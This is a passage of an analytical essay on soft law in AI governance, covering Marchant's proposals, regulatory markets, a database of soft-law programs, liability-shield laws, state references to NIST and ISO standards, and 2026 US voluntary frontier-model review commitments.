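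Finally, a robot whose sensors have failed hits a pedestrian, who sues for negligence. The pedestrian has to show that the company did not take reasonable care. The standard does not bind the court, but the company's failure to follow it can serve as evidence of carelessness. This could work against the silent competitor too, because a court may ask what a careful manufacturer would have done whether or not the company had signed up. (Some proposals would go further and protect companies that comply from certain lawsuits.)

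All three routes depend on hard law. The FTC gets its power from a statute, courts decide negligence claims, and liability insurance matters because people can sue. The routes are also subject to hard law's delays, including the slow courts that Marchant complained about in 2011. And they need a standard precise enough to test. An insurer can check whether a robot stops when its sensors fail, but it would find it much harder to check a pledge to be "socially responsible", a phrase from the principles of the Partnership on AI, which large technology companies founded.

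### A committee to coordinate the codes

The second repair is the Governance Coordinating Committee, the body that Marchant and Wallach had proposed in 2015. By 2019 companies, professional societies and governments had produced so many AI principles that a developer could hardly tell which ones overlapped or conflicted. Marchant compares the committee to an orchestra conductor. It would not write rules or replace the organizations that do. It would:

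- collect all significant programs and proposals in one place;
- look for gaps, overlaps and contradictions among them;
- warn of new problems that no program covers;
- score programs on their measures of success and on whether they meet their own goals;
- give interested groups a forum for producing recommendations;
- act as a trusted source of information for the press and the public;
- bring the relevant parties together to negotiate solutions to neglected problems.

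Scoring would probably make the most difference, since a bad public score could embarrass an organization whose code is mostly for show. Scoring would also make the committee's independence essential, but Marchant leaves open who would fund the committee, who would choose its staff, what its charter and structure would be, how outside groups would deal with it, and how it would keep its reputation as an "honest broker". If AI companies paid for the committee, it would be grading its own funders. The committee would also have no power to settle the conflicts it found between codes.

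In 2019 the global committee for AI was still a proposal. Marchant reported that people were exploring these questions while planning an international conference to discuss and possibly create the committee.

### Other remedies for the same diagnosis

The slowness of law can also support remedies other than soft law. Most of Marchant's nine remedies in 2011 would have changed hard law, and Dickinson draws another conclusion from the same evidence. In *Regulatory Markets*, Hadfield and Clark (2026) cite Marchant on the pacing problem and propose a further alternative, which they first published in 2019. Gillian Hadfield is a legal scholar at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, one of the companies their plan would regulate.

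In a regulatory market, the government decides what results it wants and licenses private regulators to achieve them. Each AI company must buy the services of a licensed regulator, but it can choose which one and switch. The regulators compete on cost and efficiency. The government audits their results and can suspend or revoke their licenses, which is meant to keep them from competing by being lenient.

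Hadfield and Clark give the example of someone using an advanced AI model to make a biological weapon. The government would set a date by which developers must hire a licensed "red-teaming" company, which attacks a model to test whether it can be made to give dangerous help. A group of experts would license companies whose methods justify high confidence that a model can resist the best attacks known. The experts would keep re-evaluating those methods and add more specific requirements as knowledge improved. The law would need to change less often, because it would state the goal and leave the methods to the private regulators.

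This proposal addresses pace at least as directly as soft law does, and it also imposes an obligation. But if only two or three companies build a certain kind of AI, they may not provide enough business for several competing regulators. Regulators may also go easy on the companies whose fees they depend on. Hadfield and Clark cite the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis as a warning of what happens when governments fail to supervise such intermediaries.

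Hadfield and Clark also charge private standards bodies with a "democratic deficit", a criticism that affects soft law in general, although they do not direct it at Marchant. When engineers wrote safety standards for steam boilers in the nineteenth century, everyone agreed that boilers should not explode. People agree less about what makes a hiring algorithm fair, and there are several statistical measures of fairness that no system can satisfy all at once. Choosing among them is a political decision, yet governments are leaving it to committees made up largely of industry experts, whom voters cannot remove. The public also cannot easily get access to the standards. Hadfield and Clark paid about $2,500 for fourteen AI standards from the International Organization for Standardization, under a license that forbade them to share copies.

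In their view, more open committees would not solve this, because the members would still not answer to the public. The objection also applies to indirect enforcement. If a court uses a private standard to judge whether a company took reasonable care, the unelected committee that wrote the standard has influenced the law.

Marchant has a good reply. He lists weak accountability among soft law's defects, and he defends soft law only as the best option while comprehensive regulation is out of reach. A regulatory market needs legislators to create a licensing system, pay for audits and require companies to buy regulation. If governments are too worried about international competition to regulate AI, they will not take these steps either. Hadfield and Clark concede that their model "cannot fix a lack of political will".

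The reply works only where that political will is missing. It is much weaker in the EU, or against a single danger such as biological weapons, for which legislators might accept a narrow licensing law even if they refused a general one. It also relies on Marchant's premise about competition between countries, and very little on the speed of the technology.

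## How well has soft law governed AI so far?

In 2021 Gutierrez and Marchant released a database of soft law programs for AI. It covers programs published up to the end of 2019, almost three years before ChatGPT, so it is a good source on how soft law for AI began but has little information about how soft law works now.

### The center's database

The project began with a scoping review, a broad search that maps what exists in a field. To qualify, a program had to fit the definition of soft law, deal with the governance or management of AI, and have appeared by December 31, 2019. The Center for Law, Science and Innovation spent a year and a half on the database, which holds 634 programs from 64 countries and regions. The researchers recorded 14 variables for each program, including its origin, its type and who led it. They also labeled its text with 15 themes and 78 sub-themes, such as transparency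 and AI literacy.

Governments led more of these programs than anyone else, which surprised Marchant. Gutierrez and Marchant report in Brookings' *How soft law is used in AI governance* that the public sector created 36 percent of them, and alliances of governments, companies and nonprofits created another 21 percent. In the United States, governments acting alone led 24 percent of programs and companies acting alone led 23 percent. In Europe, the figures were 51 percent and just over 1 percent. Soft law for AI was therefore never mainly industry self-regulation. In many cases, a government that could have proposed binding rules chose to issue guidance instead.

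Most of the programs were general documents. According to *Soft law 2.0*, 344 of them were recommendations or strategies and 158 were sets of principles, while only 60 were standards and 16 were certification or voluntary programs. Insurers and business partners can most easily check standards and certification, which together made up about 12 percent of the total.

Only about 30 percent of the programs publicly mentioned any way of enforcing or implementing them. Marchant wrote in his Carnegie Council article that about two-thirds had no public mechanism for ensuring that they would deliver on their promise. The 30 percent figure may overstate enforcement, because training employees or appointing an internal committee counted as a mechanism. However, some organizations may have had procedures that they didn't publish.

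The larger limitation is that the database records what programs contain, not what anyone did because of them. It can show that a company promised to test its products for bias, but not whether the company ran the tests or changed a product afterwards. It also can't show whether programs with enforcement mechanisms worked better than those without, which is the question that matters most to Marchant's argument.

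The ASU researchers Lucille Tournas and Diana Bowman point out in *AI Insurance* (2021) that the database includes nothing from insurance, although they think insurers' conditions fit Marchant's definition of soft law. This may partly reflect where the database's compilers looked, since insurers seldom publish their terms as governance programs. But insurers are central to Marchant's account of indirect enforcement, and nanotechnology is a weak precedent for that role. Large insurers published reports on nanotechnology's risks in the 2000s, and in 2010 one company launched a policy for manufacturers of nanomaterials. By 2021 that kind of coverage had apparently disappeared, perhaps because nobody needed it.

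### From stem cells to "Soft Law 2.0"

Marchant's main example of success comes from stem cell research. Scientists who want to publish in a leading journal must show that they followed agreed research standards, and he says this has been a powerful incentive to comply. He concludes that soft law works better when somebody can credibly enforce it indirectly and when people see it as legitimate.

Marchant gives three reasons why AI is harder to govern by soft law. AI systems are often opaque, so outsiders struggle to see what they do. The subject is also hard to understand, which keeps many affected people from helping to write the guidelines. Finally, some guidelines would cut into profits, for example by asking companies not to use AI to manipulate people. Companies have much less reason to follow these than to follow standards that make their products work with everyone else's.

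Journals also have strong influence over stem cell scientists, who need publications to have a career, whereas AI companies can sell a product without publishing anything about it.

Marchant and Gutierrez responded to these findings with "Soft Law 2.0", the title of both their essay for the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, and a 2023 law journal article. They argue that soft law programs should include incentives and mechanisms from the start. Besides indirect enforcement, the incentives include a better reputation and the chance to avoid government regulation, which is why video game publishers created their own rating system. The mechanisms for putting a program into practice can be internal, such as staff training or a budget, or involve outsiders, such as an independent auditor.

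This is sensible advice, but a code's drafters can carry out only part of it. They can write an audit into the text, but they can't make an insurer demand it or a legislature threaten regulation if companies refuse. Marchant and Gutierrez themselves say industry's use of soft law is in a "state of crisis" because of public distrust.

### Liability shields

In a more recent paper, *Private Standards as Liability Shields*, Marchant and Jordan Buckwald look to state law for the missing incentive. They propose that US states protect AI systems from liability if the systems conform to recognized, comprehensive risk management standards. They note that the federal government isn't regulating AI and threatens states that do with preemption (overriding their laws) and loss of funding, and that a patchwork of state rules could impede innovation. Under a shield law, a company that ignored the standard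 would break no rule, but it would face lawsuits without the protection that compliant competitors had.

Courts can already consider such standards case by case, but a company that wants to know in advance how much protection it will get needs a statute. So the proposal uses hard law to supply the incentive that soft law lacks, and it works only where companies fear being sued.

In *Swords and Shields*, Marchant (2025) also argues that when autonomous vehicle manufacturers are sued, courts should presume in the manufacturer's favor if it conformed to recognized safety standards and in favor of the person suing if it did not. Either side could rebut the presumption against it, for instance by showing that the standard was out of date or that the manufacturer had used a better method. He thinks conformity should almost always block punitive damages, which courts award to punish especially bad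 conduct.

He concedes several drawbacks, which Ronen Avraham sets out in a February 2026 review for Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship:

- Industry often dominates the bodies that write standards, so manufacturers could push for a weak standard and then claim protection for meeting it.
- Several standards overlap and sometimes conflict.
- A manufacturer may follow only parts of a standard, which will make lawsuits messy.
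- Many standards are under copyright and cost money, so even showing one to a jury can be difficult.

Marchant would address industry influence by giving a standard more weight when the process behind it was sound and people regard it as legitimate. That helps, but judges would have to evaluate how a technical committee did its work, which may be no easier than evaluating the product.

Avraham adds that manufacturers would have too little incentive to be careful if complying with standards they had influenced gave them full immunity. Suppose a company meets the standard, and an extra precaution would cost $1 million and prevent $3 million in expected harm. If the company must pay for the harm, it will take the precaution. With full immunity, the precaution saves it nothing. If a partial shield halves its expected liability, the precaution still saves it $1.5 million, which is more than it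 costs. The case for a shield therefore depends heavily on how complete the protection is. The Dispatch described a 2025 California bill, SB 813, that offered AI developers protection from all injury claims if they met standards set by a state-licensed private body.

Marchant says vehicle rules are so thin because the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration lacks information and expertise, and because it fears locking in design choices too early. On his account, then, the agency is partly choosing to wait.

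### State laws that refer to standards

Several states have already written private or voluntary standards into their AI laws. Most of these laws or the debates around them involve two documents. One is the AI Risk Management Framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency. The other is ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organization. Rafal Fryc, in *Incentives or Obligations?*, compares five states:

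| State | Role of outside standards |
|---|---|
| Colorado (original AI Act) | Organizations using AI must run a risk management program aligned with NIST, ISO 42001 or a similar framework; compliance also gives a defense against the state attorney general |
| Texas | Companies that comply with NIST's framework or a similar one gain a defense |
| California | Developers of the most advanced models must disclose whether and how far they use recognized standards |
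| New York | Developers must disclose how they handle such standards |
| Montana | Organizations using AI in critical infrastructure must consider such standards in their risk management |

Colorado went furthest, but a state working group later proposed removing the references to outside standards from the state's law. California and New York require companies to disclose their approach but let them choose it. Bills in Illinois, Maryland and Vermont come closer to Marchant and Buckwald's idea because they would protect companies from product liability suits.

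Referring to standards is a practical answer to the pacing problem because NIST can update its framework without a vote in any legislature. But both documents mainly describe how an organization should manage risk, so a company can follow them carefully and still release a dangerous product. Most of the pending bills also leave it unclear which other standards qualify.

Fryc notes that courts don't always accept compliance with a standard as a defense against punitive damages. They have made exceptions, for example, where a manufacturer met the standard but resisted a safer design to save money, or knew about a remaining danger and gave no warning. A complete liability shield would protect companies even in those cases.

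### Voluntary review of frontier models

The federal government has meanwhile created a large soft law program of its own. Executive Order 14409, which President Donald Trump signed on June 2, 2026, sets up a voluntary review of "frontier" models, the most advanced ones, focused on their ability to carry out or prevent cyberattacks. Under the procedure described in the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), security agencies develop a classified test to decide which models the program covers. The government then asks the developer of a covered model for up to 30 days' access before the developer releases it to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The order rules out mandatory licensing.

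A binding version of the framework was considered. President Joe Biden's 2023 order had required information-sharing with the government, but Trump scrapped it on his first day back in office. According to NOTUS, the administration's tone changed after Anthropic released Claude Mythos, a model whose ability to find security flaws alarmed intelligence officials. Some people then pushed for mandatory testing, but David Sacks, a Trump ally who had left the White House but still had influence there, secured a voluntary framework and the 30-day limit, as Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) reported.

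The program does show that soft law can be fast. Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, reported that the White House finished the testing framework by its August deadline, two months after the order. Agencies finish few major rules that quickly.

Its weaknesses are also familiar. The Congressional Research Service warned of gaps if major developers decline to take part, the definition of a covered model is too narrow, or 30 days is too short to find the risks. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the director of the National Security Agency both sets the threshold and decides which models meet it, with no outside check. It also criticizes the lack of public criteria for becoming a trusted partner, and recommends that independent, federally funded research centers assess the tests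 and that NIST publish the criteria. Because the tests are classified, outsiders will struggle to tell whether the reviews make any model safer.

The administration has used compulsion as well as seeking cooperation. The Congressional Research Service says the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities. A developer deciding whether to volunteer for review presumably knows that the government may act whether or not it volunteers.

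A broader agreement followed on September 29, 2026, after AI companies had disclosed several hacking incidents involving their models. Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). The companies agreed to adopt internal controls, hire an independent auditor to check them, and have a committee of each company's board review the results. Trump called the agreement "morally binding".

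These are the kinds of mechanism that Soft Law 2.0 recommends, and outside auditors are a real improvement on a list of principles, but the incentives are weaker. NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) quotes experts who doubt self-policing or find the language too vague, and notes that companies were already taking some of the steps. The accord does say that it may make sense to turn the steps into law "over time".

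### When soft law hardens

Two earlier American programs suggest when soft law becomes binding. Mingyan Liu (2026), in *How AI's Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers*, compares NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, which became binding on federal agencies, with the Consumer Privacy Bill of Rights, which never became binding.

NIST published the cybersecurity framework in 2014 as voluntary guidance. In 2016 officials reorganized the annual security audits of federal agencies around its categories, so agencies were already using its vocabulary when a 2017 executive order made the framework mandatory for them. Agencies had 90 days to report on how they were implementing it, and those that did badly risked cuts to their technology budgets. Government contracts spread the framework to private companies, though it remains voluntary for private critical infrastructure as a whole. Ohio,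 Iowa, Connecticut, Utah and other states later gave organizations a defense against data breach lawsuits if their security programs followed it or a similar standard, which is close to the design Marchant and Buckwald want for AI.

The Obama administration published its privacy principles in 2012 and said it would work with Congress to put them into law. Its 2015 draft bill would have let the FTC enforce them. Industry called the draft a burden on innovation, while consumer groups said it was full of loopholes and would override stronger state laws. No member of Congress sponsored the bill.

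Mingyan Liu argues that the outcomes differed because the executive branch controls its agencies' budgets and contracts but had no such control over companies that collect consumer data. It could therefore harden the cybersecurity framework without waiting for Congress. Two cases can't prove this, particularly as privacy was the more divisive subject, but the explanation is plausible and matches what Marchant says about indirect enforcement.

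Liu thinks the government can use its position as a major customer to influence AI developers. This should work for the systems it buys. It is less certain to affect whether a developer trains or releases a powerful model, especially if federal contracts bring in only a small part of the company's revenue. Government purchasing would also leave many harms to consumers unaddressed, and for those harms AI policy looks more like privacy policy than cybersecurity policy.

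### Marchant's forecasts

In 2019, Marchant predicted that comprehensive regulation of AI would not come "for some time" and that the next few years would bring "sporadic piecemeal" rules at best. When he and Gutierrez launched the database, they called soft law the most common form of AI governance and expected it to grow in importance. *Soft law 2.0* adds that soft law would be needed "now and for the immediate future". None of these forecasts has an end date, so they are hard to prove wrong.

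Marchant's predictions have held up well for the United States. There was still no general federal AI statute in November, when Rubenstein (2026) urged states in *The Myth of Inevitability* to protect their citizens unless Congress acts. States now have a good many AI laws, but these are the piecemeal regulation Marchant expected. Even the hacking incidents led to a voluntary accord rather than the drastic response he thought a disaster might bring. His premise about international competition helps explain this. On the day of the accord, Trump promised never to stifle AI's growth and described its development as a race with China that would have one winner.

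Marchant's 2019 forecast that AI would not be comprehensively regulated for "some time" was right for the European Union only in the short run. When he wrote, the European Commission had proposed no new AI rules, but his paper noted that many members of the European Parliament wanted them and that the Commission might review the law. He was correct if "some time" meant the next few years, but if he meant that AI was unsuited to comprehensive regulation, the EU's legislators disagreed and passed the AI Act.

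Soft law was expected to keep growing in importance, but binding law now leads in the EU. Companies are supposed to use private technical standards to show that they comply with it, so soft law has become part of how hard law works. The standards have been one of the slower parts of this system, and their lateness helped to delay the duties for high-risk AI. That counts against the assumption that private standards can keep up with AI when legislation can't.
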